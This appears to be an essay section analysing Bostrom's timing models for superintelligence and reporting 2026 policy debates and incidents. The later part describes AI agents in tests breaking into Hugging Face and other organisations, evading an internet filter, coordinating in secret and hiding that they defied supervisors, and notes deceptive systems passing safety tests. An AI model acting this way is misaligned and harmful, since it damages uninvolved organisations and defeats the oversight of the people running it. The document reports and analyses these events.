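In his simplest calculation, the average person has 40 years left to live without superintelligence. He supposes that a superintelligence could keep everyone's yearly risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07%. Life expectancy would then be 1/0.0007, or roughly 1,400 years. If building it kills everyone at once with probability x, building it raises life expectancy whenever (1 − x) × 1,400 is more than 40, which is true for any x below about 97%.

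The 97% limit depends almost entirely on the figure of 1,400 years. If a superintelligence did not solve ageing and added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33%. The calculation also compares building superintelligence immediately with never building it, but the *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for a prohibition that could end, so the relevant choice for its signatories is between building now and later.

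### Building now or in ten years

Suppose success gives everyone alive 1,000 more years and failure kills everyone immediately. If building now carries a 20% risk of failure, it gives each person 0.8 × 1,000 = 800 expected years. Waiting ten years would cut the risk to 10%, but some people would die during the wait.

If 1% of people die each year, about 90.4% survive the decade. Waiting is worth about 814 years (0.904 × 0.9 × 1,000), plus the roughly nine years that the average person lives during the wait. The total is about 823 years, so waiting is better. If 2% die each year, the total falls to about 744 and building now is better. The two options are equal at a death rate of about 1.3% a year.

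| Yearly risk of death | Roughly whose risk this is | Build now | Wait ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.07% | A healthy 20-year-old in a rich country | 800 | 904 |
| 0.8% | The world's population today | 800 | 840 |
| 1% | Illustration | 800 | 823 |
| 2% | Illustration | 800 | 744 |
| 2.5% | The rate in Bostrom's model | 800 | 707 |
| 7% | Someone old or seriously ill | 800 | 442 |

The second row follows from Bostrom's own figure of 170,000 deaths a day. That is about 62 million deaths a year, or about 0.8% of a population of 8.2 billion, and at that rate waiting is the better choice.

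Bostrom's model uses a constant death rate of 2.5% a year, about three times the current rate of about 0.8%. He chose 2.5% because it gives an average of 40 more years of life. But real death rates start low and climb as people age. At a constant 2.5%, about 22% of the people now alive would die within ten years, compared with fewer than 8% at 0.8%. The higher rate is reasonable for a wait of half a century but much too high for a wait of a few years.

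This matters because most of the waits he recommends are short. In his timing model, safety research reduces the risk of catastrophe by a fixed proportion each year, and the best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to

(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r)

Here m₀ is the yearly death rate before superintelligence, m₁ is the rate after it, and r is the rate at which research reduces the risk. While the risk is above this level, another year of research saves more expected life than that year's deaths take away.

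If research cuts the risk by 10% a year, r is about 0.105. With Bostrom's death rates, the formula gives a launch threshold of 18.6%, and the risk takes about eight months to fall that far from 20%. With a death rate of 0.8%, the threshold is 6.4%, which takes almost 11 years to reach. Even with a death rate of 1%, which allows for the same people growing older, the wait is more than eight years. So someone who accepts Bostrom's ethics and method could still support a pause of about a decade.

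### Discounting and fates worse than death

A person who discounts the future values a year of life less the later it comes. Discounting usually favours waiting, because it reduces the value of the centuries that success would bring much more than the value of the ordinary years lived in the meantime. In the ten-year example, at a discount rate of 5% a year, 1,000 years of life are worth only about 20 years now. With a death rate of 2%, building now is worth about 16.0 discounted years and waiting about 16.1, so waiting becomes slightly better.

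Bostrom also considers that life after superintelligence might be better as well as longer, which favours speed, and that people might value their thousandth year less than their fiftieth, which favours caution. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* shows how much these assumptions change the answer when research cuts the risk by 10% a year. Each row of the table after the first adds an assumption to the row above.

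| Assumption | Best wait if the risk starts at 20% | Best wait if the risk starts at 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Every year of life counts equally | 8.1 months | 9.4 years |
| People discount the future by 3% a year | 2.6 years | 11.3 years |
| Life after success is twice as good | None | 6.7 years |
| Extra years matter less to people who already have many | 1.1 years | 8.4 years |

In the last case with a starting risk of 50%, the launch Bostrom calls "optimal" still has a 20.6% chance of killing everyone.

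In all these models, the worst outcome is immediate death. In the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, several readers objected that a superintelligence might instead keep people alive in misery, or help a few powerful people dominate everyone else forever. Suppose that half the failures in the ten-year example led to 1,000 years as bad as the good years would be good. Building now would then be worth 700 good years. With a death rate of 2%, waiting would be worth about 703, so this possibility also reverses the result.

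### Who has agreed to the operation?

Unlike a heart patient choosing surgery for herself, a company that launched a superintelligence would be deciding for more than eight billion people, whose interests differ. In the ten-year example, the healthy 20-year-old would lose about 104 expected years if superintelligence were built now, while the seriously ill person would gain about 358. Bostrom recognises this conflict and points out that an earlier launch looks better if a society gives extra weight to the worst off, because people who are old, ill or poor tend to have less to lose or less time to wait. He does not say that a society has to weigh interests this way.

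Those people may not want the gamble, though. A grandmother might prefer dying at 85 to exposing her grandchildren to a 20% risk of death. Haggstrom, who at 58 is older than most of the people at risk, calls AI accelerationism "abhorrent" in present circumstances in *Full speed ahead*. Bostrom himself observes that few people would accept even a coin flip between doubling their remaining life and dying immediately.

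Average life expectancy can also rise when most people die. Bostrom says in a footnote that the risk in his models could stand for the expected share of humanity that dies. If a launch killed 97% of people and gave each survivor 1,400 years, the average remaining life would be 42 years, slightly more than the present 40. Bostrom offers 97% only as the risk below which life expectancy rises, but the example shows why an average cannot replace consent.

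A prohibition would also lack some people's consent. A dying man who wants to take the risk has not agreed to a law that stops anyone from building what might cure him. Requiring everyone's agreement would rule out both building superintelligence and prohibiting it, so the fairest solution is probably a public decision that everyone can take part in. The *Statement*'s condition of strong public support is an attempt at such a decision.

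### What future people would change

If future people count as much as existing ones, the choice in the ten-year example is no longer close. Waiting cuts the risk by ten percentage points, and *Astronomical Waste* implies that this reduction would be worth a delay of more than 100 million years.

Most people probably hold a view somewhere in between. One reader of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* proposed a crude rule under which existing people would give up 10% of their life expectancy for the sake of all future generations. In Bostrom's first model, where the risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year, this rule extends the best wait from eight months to almost 11 years and lowers the risk at launch from about 19% to about 6%.

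Binder's *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021) concluded that a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity, and that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept a higher one. Elderly executives might therefore accept more risk than is good for humanity, which is a reason not to let them decide when to launch.

Readers disputed how much people care about posterity. One cited falling birth rates and a survey in which people, when asked in the most straightforward way, did not find human extinction uniquely bad. Another noted that governments plan for nuclear waste over centuries. The evidence is mixed, but under the 10% rule, concern for posterity need not be very strong to turn a wait of months into one of years.

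### Moving fast and then pausing

Bostrom advises developers to be "swift to harbor, slow to berth", moving quickly until they have a system capable of AGI, then pausing before they use it widely. He expects safety research to speed up at that point because researchers could study the actual system and use it in their work. In his main scenarios, the risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for about four months and then 25% a year for the next year, which nearly halves it. Many of his recommended pauses end when this fast progress does, after 1.3 years.

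These rates are assumptions, and Bostrom's earlier work is a reason to doubt them. In 2012 he argued that an agent might behave well in the laboratory only while it needed people. Yet his model of safety testing assumes that a system with a 50% chance of causing catastrophe fails each test half the time. A deceptive system might pass every test, which would lead developers to launch it sooner when they should wait.

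The plan also requires someone to be able to stop at the last moment. Bostrom thinks the least harmful pause is one in which the leading developer uses its lead to take extra precautions, but he estimates that any lead is now only a few months. Longer pauses would require government involvement. He warns that a government might exempt its military, that pausing too early might discredit later pauses, and that a temporary pause might become permanent. He also fears that chips and algorithms would keep improving during a pause, and that AI would then advance dangerously fast once the pause ended. Stopping that research too would prevent the sudden advance but make a permanent ban more likely.

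Clark (2026) introduced Bostrom's paper in issue 445 of his newsletter, *Import AI*, with the words "so we should go for it". Bostrom is more careful, writing that his analysis does not on its own support any particular policy.

### Could narrower AI lengthen lives?

Bostrom accepts that the case for taking the risk is much weaker if people can live far longer without superintelligence. He thinks it might make sense to wait 50 years to launch AGI if people became confident that the rate of age-related decline would drop by 90% within five years, since most people now alive could then expect to survive the wait.

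In the ten-year example, building superintelligence now is better at a death rate of 2% but not below about 1.3%. Medicine that reduced deaths during the decade by a little over a third would therefore reverse the result, even without curing ageing. The treatments would have to reach people worldwide, not only those who could pay for them first.

Bostrom doubts that AI short of AGI would lower death rates quickly, because new treatments need long clinical trials and then take years to reach most patients. But in his models, the death rate falls as soon as somebody successfully launches a superintelligence. A superintelligence's treatments would also need trials, unless people trusted its predictions enough to skip them, so a fair comparison has to apply the same delays to both kinds of AI.

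One critic complained that the paper calculates what would follow from such medical progress but never estimates how likely it is. In a scenario where AGI is already available and carries a 50% risk, the best pause is 1.3 years. If medicine alone had already brought death rates down to the level Bostrom expects from superintelligence, the best pause would be 6.3 years, or 14.9 years if people also discounted the future by 1.5% a year instead of 3%.

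Several kinds of evidence would help to settle the matter:

- **What holds back research on ageing.** If the main obstacle is a shortage of good ideas, greater intelligence should help a great deal. If it is a shortage of data and the time that trials take, a superintelligence would face the same obstacle, and governments could start to reduce it now by paying for more trials.
- **Whether researchers can measure ageing quickly.** A blood test that reliably predicted a treatment's effect on lifespan would give narrow AI a clear target, as known protein structures did for AlphaFold.
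- **Whether the treatments work in people.** The best evidence would be large trials in which treatments designed with narrow AI reduced deaths from several diseases of old age at once. Longer-lived mice would be weaker evidence.
- **Whether medical research needs general agents.** Researchers could give the same problems to specialised tools and to more general systems, and compare the results. A small difference would leave little medical reason to accept the extra danger.

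Nobody can be confident that narrow AI would be enough until there is evidence for it, but Bostrom's calculation relies on equally uncertain assumptions about what a superintelligence could do.

Some readers suggested cryonics, since people frozen today could wait for a safer superintelligence. Bostrom replied that current methods might preserve people well enough, but that almost nobody uses them. Cryonics might still suit a transhumanist who wants even a small chance of survival, because if it fails it kills nobody else.

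### Superintelligence as a successor

The argument that superintelligence should be humanity's successor does not depend on medical benefits. Mindplex's *The misguided crusade against superintelligence* (2025), published three days after the *Statement*, says that giving birth to "our superintelligent mind children" is humanity's cosmic destiny and duty, and concludes "full speed ahead, and the universe will provide". The writer hopes that flesh-and-blood people will remain relevant but does not make that a condition for building superintelligence.

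Most of the essay's arguments are practical. It predicts that a ban in the West would leave superintelligence to China, rogue states and criminals, and that only a good superintelligence could protect people from a bad one. This last argument holds only if developers know how to make a good one, because otherwise a superintelligence built for protection is another danger. The essay also calls for "robust governance", which is hard to combine with building superintelligence at full speed.

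The Mindplex essay does not explain why anyone has a duty to create such minds. The philosopher Derek Shiller had offered a fuller argument in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017), which runs roughly as follows:

1. If people can give future generations a much better world at a comparatively small cost to themselves, they have a strong moral reason to do so.
2. People may soon be able to create artificial beings with whatever physical and mental traits they choose.
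3. Such beings could have better lives than human beings do.
4. People should therefore arrange for humanity to die out and leave the planet's resources to them.

In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom estimated that the stars of the Virgo Supercluster could support about 10^23 biological lives a century, or 10^38 if computers ran the minds instead. He did not argue for replacing humanity, but anyone who thinks each of those lives matters equally has to explain why the stars should support the smaller biological population rather than the larger digital one.

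### Why a superior mind might be a poor successor

Existing people have not consented to being replaced. A supporter might answer that every generation gives way to the next without being asked, but children do not usually cause their parents' deaths, and parents choose to have them. The lack of consent is a decisive objection to a launch that might kill everyone, but a much weaker one to a gradual change in which people live out their lives and freely choose to have fewer children.

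Greater intelligence does not guarantee consciousness either. If unconscious AIs filled 10^13 solar systems, there would be no conscious lives there to count, and humanity would have given up its future for nothing. Greater intelligence also does not guarantee good values, as Bostrom's orthogonality thesis implies.

Shiller's argument partly avoids both problems because it assumes that people can choose the traits of the beings they create. Supporters of a prohibition say nobody has this ability. His argument therefore does not support full-speed development. It could justify building successors only after scientists had learned how to give them good values and tell whether they were conscious.

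Transhumanists can reject the successor argument, because replacing people is different from enhancing them, and the people replaced get none of the benefit. A supporter of the argument could reply that only the amount of good in the world matters, not who enjoys it. That position is consistent, but accepting it means giving up the personal freedom and longer life that draw many people to transhumanism.

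The successor argument is also hard to combine with the argument from saving lives, which relies on giving little or no weight to minds that do not yet exist and so offers no reason to want a successor. The successor argument gives those minds enormous weight, and *Astronomical Waste* shows that anyone who does so should accept a very long delay for a small gain in safety. Another century of research would be well worth it if it raised the chance of conscious and decent successors by even one percentage point. The main exception is a delay that becomes permanent, because then the successors would never exist. Someone who wants them therefore has good reason to oppose a permanent ban, but much less reason to oppose a conditional one.

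## 2026: agents exceed their limits and politicians take up the ban

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the computers of Hugging Face, the company where Margaret Mitchell and her colleagues had argued against fully autonomous agents the year before. By the end of September, two members of Congress had introduced a bill to ban superintelligence permanently, and President Trump had told the United Nations that he would encourage it.

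### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI had tried to isolate the agents in a cyber evaluation, which tests how well agents can attack computer systems. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 of them nevertheless exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and about 700 joined the attack. According to MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026), OpenAI later acknowledged that its system had also accessed four other publicly available services.

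OpenAI was slow to notice its agents' role in the attack. The attack ran from 11 to 13 July and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, but OpenAI identified its own agents as the likely attackers only on 20 July, according to its technical report on the incident. A press release from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, puts the delay at nearly two weeks, whereas OpenAI's dates give nine days from the start of the attack. Even on the shorter count, an emergency off-switch would have been no use, because the agents had finished a week before OpenAI identified them.

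Axios reports in *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) that the agents wanted answers to their assignment, while METR thought they were mainly trying to understand how the test's scoring program worked. In both accounts, the agents treated another company's computers as a means to a better score, much as Omohundro's chess robot would treat money or computing power.

The agents' messages fit his argument less well. Sanders's office quotes one that reads "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." An agent that reasons this way is not trying to preserve itself. Bostrom had allowed for this exception in programs that can copy themselves. But a few lines that a senator's staff picked from tens of thousands are weak evidence of how the agents reasoned in general.

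### Breaches elsewhere

On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during tests dating back to April. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) names Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5 and an internal model, and reports that malicious code from Mythos 5 ran on 15 systems. Outside evaluators provided the test environments, according to MeriTalk. Meta also acknowledged that one of its models had hacked another company during a test.

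Anthropic and Meta both blamed misconfigured tests that had given the models internet access. This explains how the models reached the internet, but not why they attacked real organisations. The attacks may also have been innocent mistakes, since breaking in is the assignment in a hacking exercise and an agent may be unable to tell a real company from an imitation one. That defence is much weaker for the Hugging Face attack, because Axios reports that those agents acknowledged to one another that they were going against their supervisors' instructions, and tried to hide it.

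OpenAI's agents also probed US government websites during the summer, according to the Associated Press report *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (2026). Probing a site is less serious than breaking into it, but the sites' owners had not agreed to take part in a test. On 20 September, an agent in a training run got past a filter on its internet access and asked an outside chatbot questions, and OpenAI stopped the run.

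The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, studied similar behaviour in a simulation. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) describes tests of an early version of Astra, OpenAI's newest model, without the filters that normally block dangerous cyber activity. In 29.2% of runs, Astra attacked targets outside its assignment without being asked to. An older OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so in 6.3% of runs. The Institute has also counted 19 unsanctioned actions in a set of 122 runs, spread across 10 of them.

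### How often do agents exceed their limits?

Agents took an unsanctioned action in ten of 122 runs, or about 8%. If the runs were independent, that result is consistent with a true rate of about 4.5% to 14%. The larger uncertainty is whether the rate applies outside the laboratory. Testers choose situations in which an agent has an opportunity to misbehave, and they sometimes switch off safeguards to find out what it can do. Someone who asks an agent to book a dental appointment gives it fewer opportunities and leaves the safeguards on, so the rate in everyday use may be lower. The tests could also understate the rate, because an agent that recognises a test might behave better than usual.

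The Hugging Face attack is even harder to express as a rate. About 58% of the agents joined in, but they were in contact with one another, so this was closer to one failure involving 700 agents than to 700 separate failures. One message read "We should obey collective". Relying on some of the agents to restrain the others would not have worked. This is a problem for Goertzel's supporters if they expect many independent AGIs to keep a dangerous one in check. However, those agents all came from one developer, and systems from different developers might not cooperate so readily.

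The incidents show that agents can exceed their authorised scope and reach outsiders, even at some of the richest and most safety-conscious companies in the industry, though they do not establish how risky agents are in ordinary use. This is direct support for limits on autonomy. Because none of the agents was a superintelligence, the incidents support a ban on superintelligence only indirectly, by making it harder to believe that the same companies could contain a far more capable system.

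Tests exist to find such behaviour before customers encounter it, and a company that stopped testing would be more dangerous. But the organisations that the agents broke into had not agreed to take part, and a test that harms outsiders has failed as a safeguard, even if the developer learns from it.

### What employees and executives asked for

In July more than 1,000 scientists at the leading AI companies warned that AI might advance "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems". NDTV's *Bernie Sanders' New Bill Can Send OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs To Jail* (2026) reports that Sanders quoted the warning when he called for a ban. The warning is about the speed of progress, so people who want to slow AI down can cite it without supporting a ban on superintelligence.

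Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, took that middle position in an essay of 12 September, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. As the news agency ANI reported, he set out three steps:

- Outside evaluators would work inside AI companies.
- The companies would coordinate how quickly they advance.
- Countries would cooperate worldwide.

Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, pledged to match it, and Elon Musk posted "Dario is right".

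The first step is the easiest, because a company can let evaluators in without falling behind its rivals. The second and third would put it at a disadvantage unless its rivals slowed down too, as executives had been saying for months. In January, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he would support a pause if he knew that other companies and countries had also paused. In February, according to a release from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office about an earlier bill, Amodei said he was "absolutely in favor of trying" to slow down if other countries did. If these executives are sincere, a treaty with inspections would give them what they want, but their statements will have no effect if nobody moves first.

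### The laboratories' pauses

OpenAI and Anthropic did stop some of their work. On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and error, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. It kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says that the company halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

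Sanders's office claimed on 3 September that none of the companies had taken "meaningful steps" to honour their earlier promises to stop if their technology became unsafe. This overlooks the August pauses, but his scepticism about them is understandable. OpenAI began releasing Astra on the day of the statement, and Anthropic had weakened its promise in February. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors.

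After the incident of 20 September, OpenAI said it would begin a broader pause, covering all other "training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use (defined broadly)" for its most capable models. Inference means running a finished model. If "with tool-use" applies to all three activities, OpenAI could still ask these models questions but could not let them act through other software, which temporarily made them something like Karnofsky's tool AI. OpenAI also shelved the October release of a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*, 2026).

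These decisions show that a leading company can stop when it wants to, which some opponents of a prohibition have doubted. OpenAI said it would resume once it was confident in its additional safeguards. The pause is therefore a conditional prohibition, but the company sets the conditions and decides when it has met them.

### Two definitions from one senator

Bernie Sanders, an independent senator from Vermont, announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September with Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus. Axios called Sanders the first prominent American politician to propose an outright ban. He had already introduced a bill in March to stop the construction of new data centres until Congress passed AI safeguards.

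In a post on X, Sanders described superintelligence as "an artificial mind smarter than any human, capable of operating independently beyond our control". This definition combines the two objections that recur throughout the debate, one to superhuman intelligence and the other to autonomy. On a natural reading, a system has to meet both conditions, so a machine that only answered questions would not qualify, however intelligent it was.

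The bill defines superintelligence differently. According to Sanders and Casar's summary of the same date, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a system would count if it could either "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of domains or tasks, or plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. A system that could easily be modified to pass the first test would also count.

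The word "match" would have made this a ban on AGI as well. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said on the day of the announcement that Astra might be powerful enough to qualify as AGI. If he was right, the summary's wording covered a product that OpenAI had just begun to release.

Sanders and Casar had narrowed the first test by the time they introduced the bill on 23 September. In their new press release, reprinted in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, a system meets that test only if it "exceeds" human performance across "most domains". The release still joins the tests with "or", so the question-answering machine would be illegal even if it never took an action of its own. The law would therefore be stricter than Sanders's description of it.

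"Most domains" is also a lower bar than the "essentially all cognitive tasks" of the 2025 *Statement on Superintelligence*. The release does not specify which humans a system has to exceed. If the standard is the well-educated adult whom Hendrycks and colleagues use to define AGI, a system could be illegal even if it were well below the level of the best specialists. A company trying to comply would have to guess which standard a court would apply.

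### Precursors and the question of control

The bill deals with control mainly through a second list. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that it would ban systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", including the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceive humans, and modify their own functions. *美國民主黨擬推法案永久禁超級AI 違規比照核武級可囚20年* (2026), from the Hong Kong news site HK01, also lists evading shutdown commands, carrying out unauthorised cyberattacks, and recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds more advanced versions of itself.

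Omohundro predicted several of these tendencies, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face displayed at least one. But the capacity to deceive is a poor dividing line. Scher and colleagues pointed out that leading models already lie to users at times, so a literal reading might ban most systems now on sale. *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* (Tom's Guide, 2026) predicts that the bill would not automatically prohibit every existing chatbot. Regulators could come closer to that result by banning only systems that deceive people reliably or in ways that defeat oversight.

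### How the pause would work

Besides the permanent ban, the bill contains a temporary pause on advanced AI, which would cover systems trained with at least 10^25 operations, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* (2026). Companies could not train, modify or fine-tune such systems, or deploy any they had not yet released. The pause would end once a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had written the required safety rules.

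The limit is ten times the one Scher and colleagues propose for their treaty. It would have allowed DeepSeek-R1 to be trained, which their limit would have ruled out. The head of the new department would adjust the limit every year, which is a sensible answer to the objection that fixed limits weaken as training becomes more efficient. But the president would appoint that person, and a president who disliked the law could choose someone willing to raise the limit.

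The pause might never end if "fully staffed" has its usual meaning, because government departments nearly always have vacancies. The ban on modifying covered systems might also stop a company from retraining a released model to remove a dangerous flaw, unless the bill exempts repairs.

After the pause, companies would have to submit plans to the department before developing an advanced system and get its final approval before releasing one to the public. The first requirement matters more for incidents like those of 2026, because the Hugging Face attack happened during testing and an inspection just before release would have come too late. The department would also monitor systems at every stage and could order companies to disconnect them from the internet, which might have helped.

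Company decision-makers who recklessly broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years. Other employees could lose the right to work in the industry for ten years. The government could also dissolve a company, which the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty". These penalties are much harsher than Aguirre's liability rules, and they would apply before anyone was harmed. They still might not deter executives who sincerely believed that their system fell below the threshold, especially when the threshold is unclear.

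### Support and objections

*Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that several employees of AI companies endorsed the bill. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said that superintelligence could go "extremely right or extremely wrong" and that "we shouldn't be playing such games". He accepts that it could bring the benefits Bostrom emphasises but still opposes taking the risk.

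Some people worried about superintelligence disagreed. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the campaign group Alliance for Secure AI, praised the sponsors for taking the danger seriously but wanted "a more measured approach". He had earlier called for an enforceable agreement between Trump and President Xi Jinping of China. Casar acknowledged that some people, including in the technology industry, object to a compulsory US pause without such an agreement.

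That objection is serious. The bill would tell the government to seek international agreements, but the American pause would begin whether or not China joined. Setting up a new department and writing its rules could easily take longer than the six months or so that Scher and colleagues estimated a Chinese company would need to catch up. Trump told the United Nations that the United States was ahead of China "by a lot". If he is right, the country could pause for longer than the six-month estimate suggests without losing its lead.

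The ban's permanence will also bother people who could accept a temporary one. Unlike the 2025 *Statement*, the bill sets no conditions for lifting the ban, so Congress would have to repeal the law to end it, even if researchers had solved the control problem. Casar stressed that the bill would not pause all AI and said he was excited about possible "medical breakthroughs", but that would do little to reassure a transhumanist who thinks only a superintelligence could cure ageing.

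### Trump and the White House Accord

Trump rejected any slowdown. "We're going to encourage it, not rein it in," he said of superintelligence at the United Nations on 22 September, according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. He repeated his opposition to what he called a "globalist scheme to control" AI. He also told the assembly that whoever wins superintelligence wins, which assumes that the winner could control it.

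Trump may not have meant superintelligence in the technical sense. In the same speech he announced that the government would call AI "super intelligence" from then on, because "artificial" makes it sound fake. Tom's Guide points out in *Trump wants to rebrand AI as 'Super Intelligence'* that a government report on the risks of "super intelligence" could now be about ChatGPT or about a hypothetical machine smarter than any human. A law against superintelligence would be harder to explain to the public when the government uses almost the same term for ordinary AI.

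On 29 September six technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. They came from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and SpaceX, which owns Musk's AI company, xAI. Hindustan Times' *Trump's safety accord says it's 'super intelligence', not AI* describes four layers of checks:

1. Each company monitors its models for dangerous abilities and for behaviour it did not intend, and tries to prevent them from hacking other systems.
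2. An internal team checks whether those controls work.
3. Independent outsiders assess them too.
4. A committee of the company's board reviews the reports.

The first layer responds to the summer's incidents, and outside auditors might notice a badly configured test before an agent does. But the accord contains no penalties and does not stop a company from training a more capable model. A company could follow all four layers while building a superintelligence. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and told reporters that the companies "have to self-police". The accord's text leaves open government regulation later.

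### Narrower bills

Other politicians tried to limit what agents may do without banning superintelligence. In early September, Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced the Stop Rogue AI Act, Common Dreams reported. The bill would have a federal standards agency publish voluntary guidelines on how organisations can deploy agents safely.

Two Democratic senators, Chris Coons and Jack Reed, proposed a bill on military AI, which Axios described before it was introduced. It would require human oversight and a manual override for autonomous weapons "until AI systems achieve a reliability threshold", and would forbid AI to decide to launch a nuclear weapon. The false missile alarm of 1980 is a good argument for the nuclear rule. The reliability threshold is more doubtful, because it would require human control only until the machines were reliable enough. People who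 think a human should answer for every killing would want to keep that control even over a weapon that never made mistakes.

The table compares these proposals with the other responses.

| Response | Does it limit autonomy? | Does it limit capability? | Whom does it bind? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sanders and Casar's bill | Partly, by banning systems that can evade shutdown or change themselves | Yes, through the ban and the pause | Nobody unless it becomes law |
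| Coons and Reed's bill | Yes, in military systems | No | Nobody unless it becomes law |
| Stop Rogue AI Act | It would only give advice | No | Nobody, even if it became law |
| Amodei's proposals | Not directly | They would slow its growth | Anthropic and OpenAI, by their own promise to admit evaluators |
| OpenAI's September pause | Yes, for its most capable models | Yes, while training stops | OpenAI, by its own choice |
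| White House Accord | Partly, through controls against unintended hacking | No | Six companies, without penalties |
| Trump's order on terminology | No | No | Federal agencies |

The order on what to call AI is the only entry in the table with legal force, and it applies only to the government's own documents.

### After the midterm elections

Sanders's bill, S. 5493, went to the Senate Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation. Casar's version, H.R. 10538, went to the House Committee on Oversight and Government Reform. Both were still in committee in early November, and Republicans controlled both chambers.

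On 3 November the Democrats won the House and the Senate. The next day Yassamin Ansari, an Arizona Democrat and one of the bill's original sponsors, called for her party to put a pause on advanced AI and a ban on superintelligence at the top of its agenda "on day 1". Tom's Hardware's *Congresswoman calls for artificial superintelligence ban after Democrats' seismic midterm sweep* reports that most voters who faced ballot questions on AI data centres opposed the centres. Those votes are a poor guide to opinion on superintelligence, because people had complained about electricity bills and noise as well as about AI.

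A man who said he had terminal lung cancer replied to Ansari and asked her to reconsider, because medical research that used AI might save his life. He is in the same position as the patient in Bostrom's surgery comparison. But the bill would allow AI research below its limits to continue, so how much the pause would harm him depends on whether the help he needs would come from a specialised medical system or from the next large general model.

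The election did not bring the ban much closer to becoming law. Bills that have not passed lapse when a new Congress begins in January, so the sponsors have to reintroduce theirs. A ban would normally need 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster. Trump could then veto it, and overriding him would take a two-thirds vote in both chambers. Unless he changes his mind or many Republicans turn against him, a permanent ban is unlikely to become law before his term ends in January 2029.
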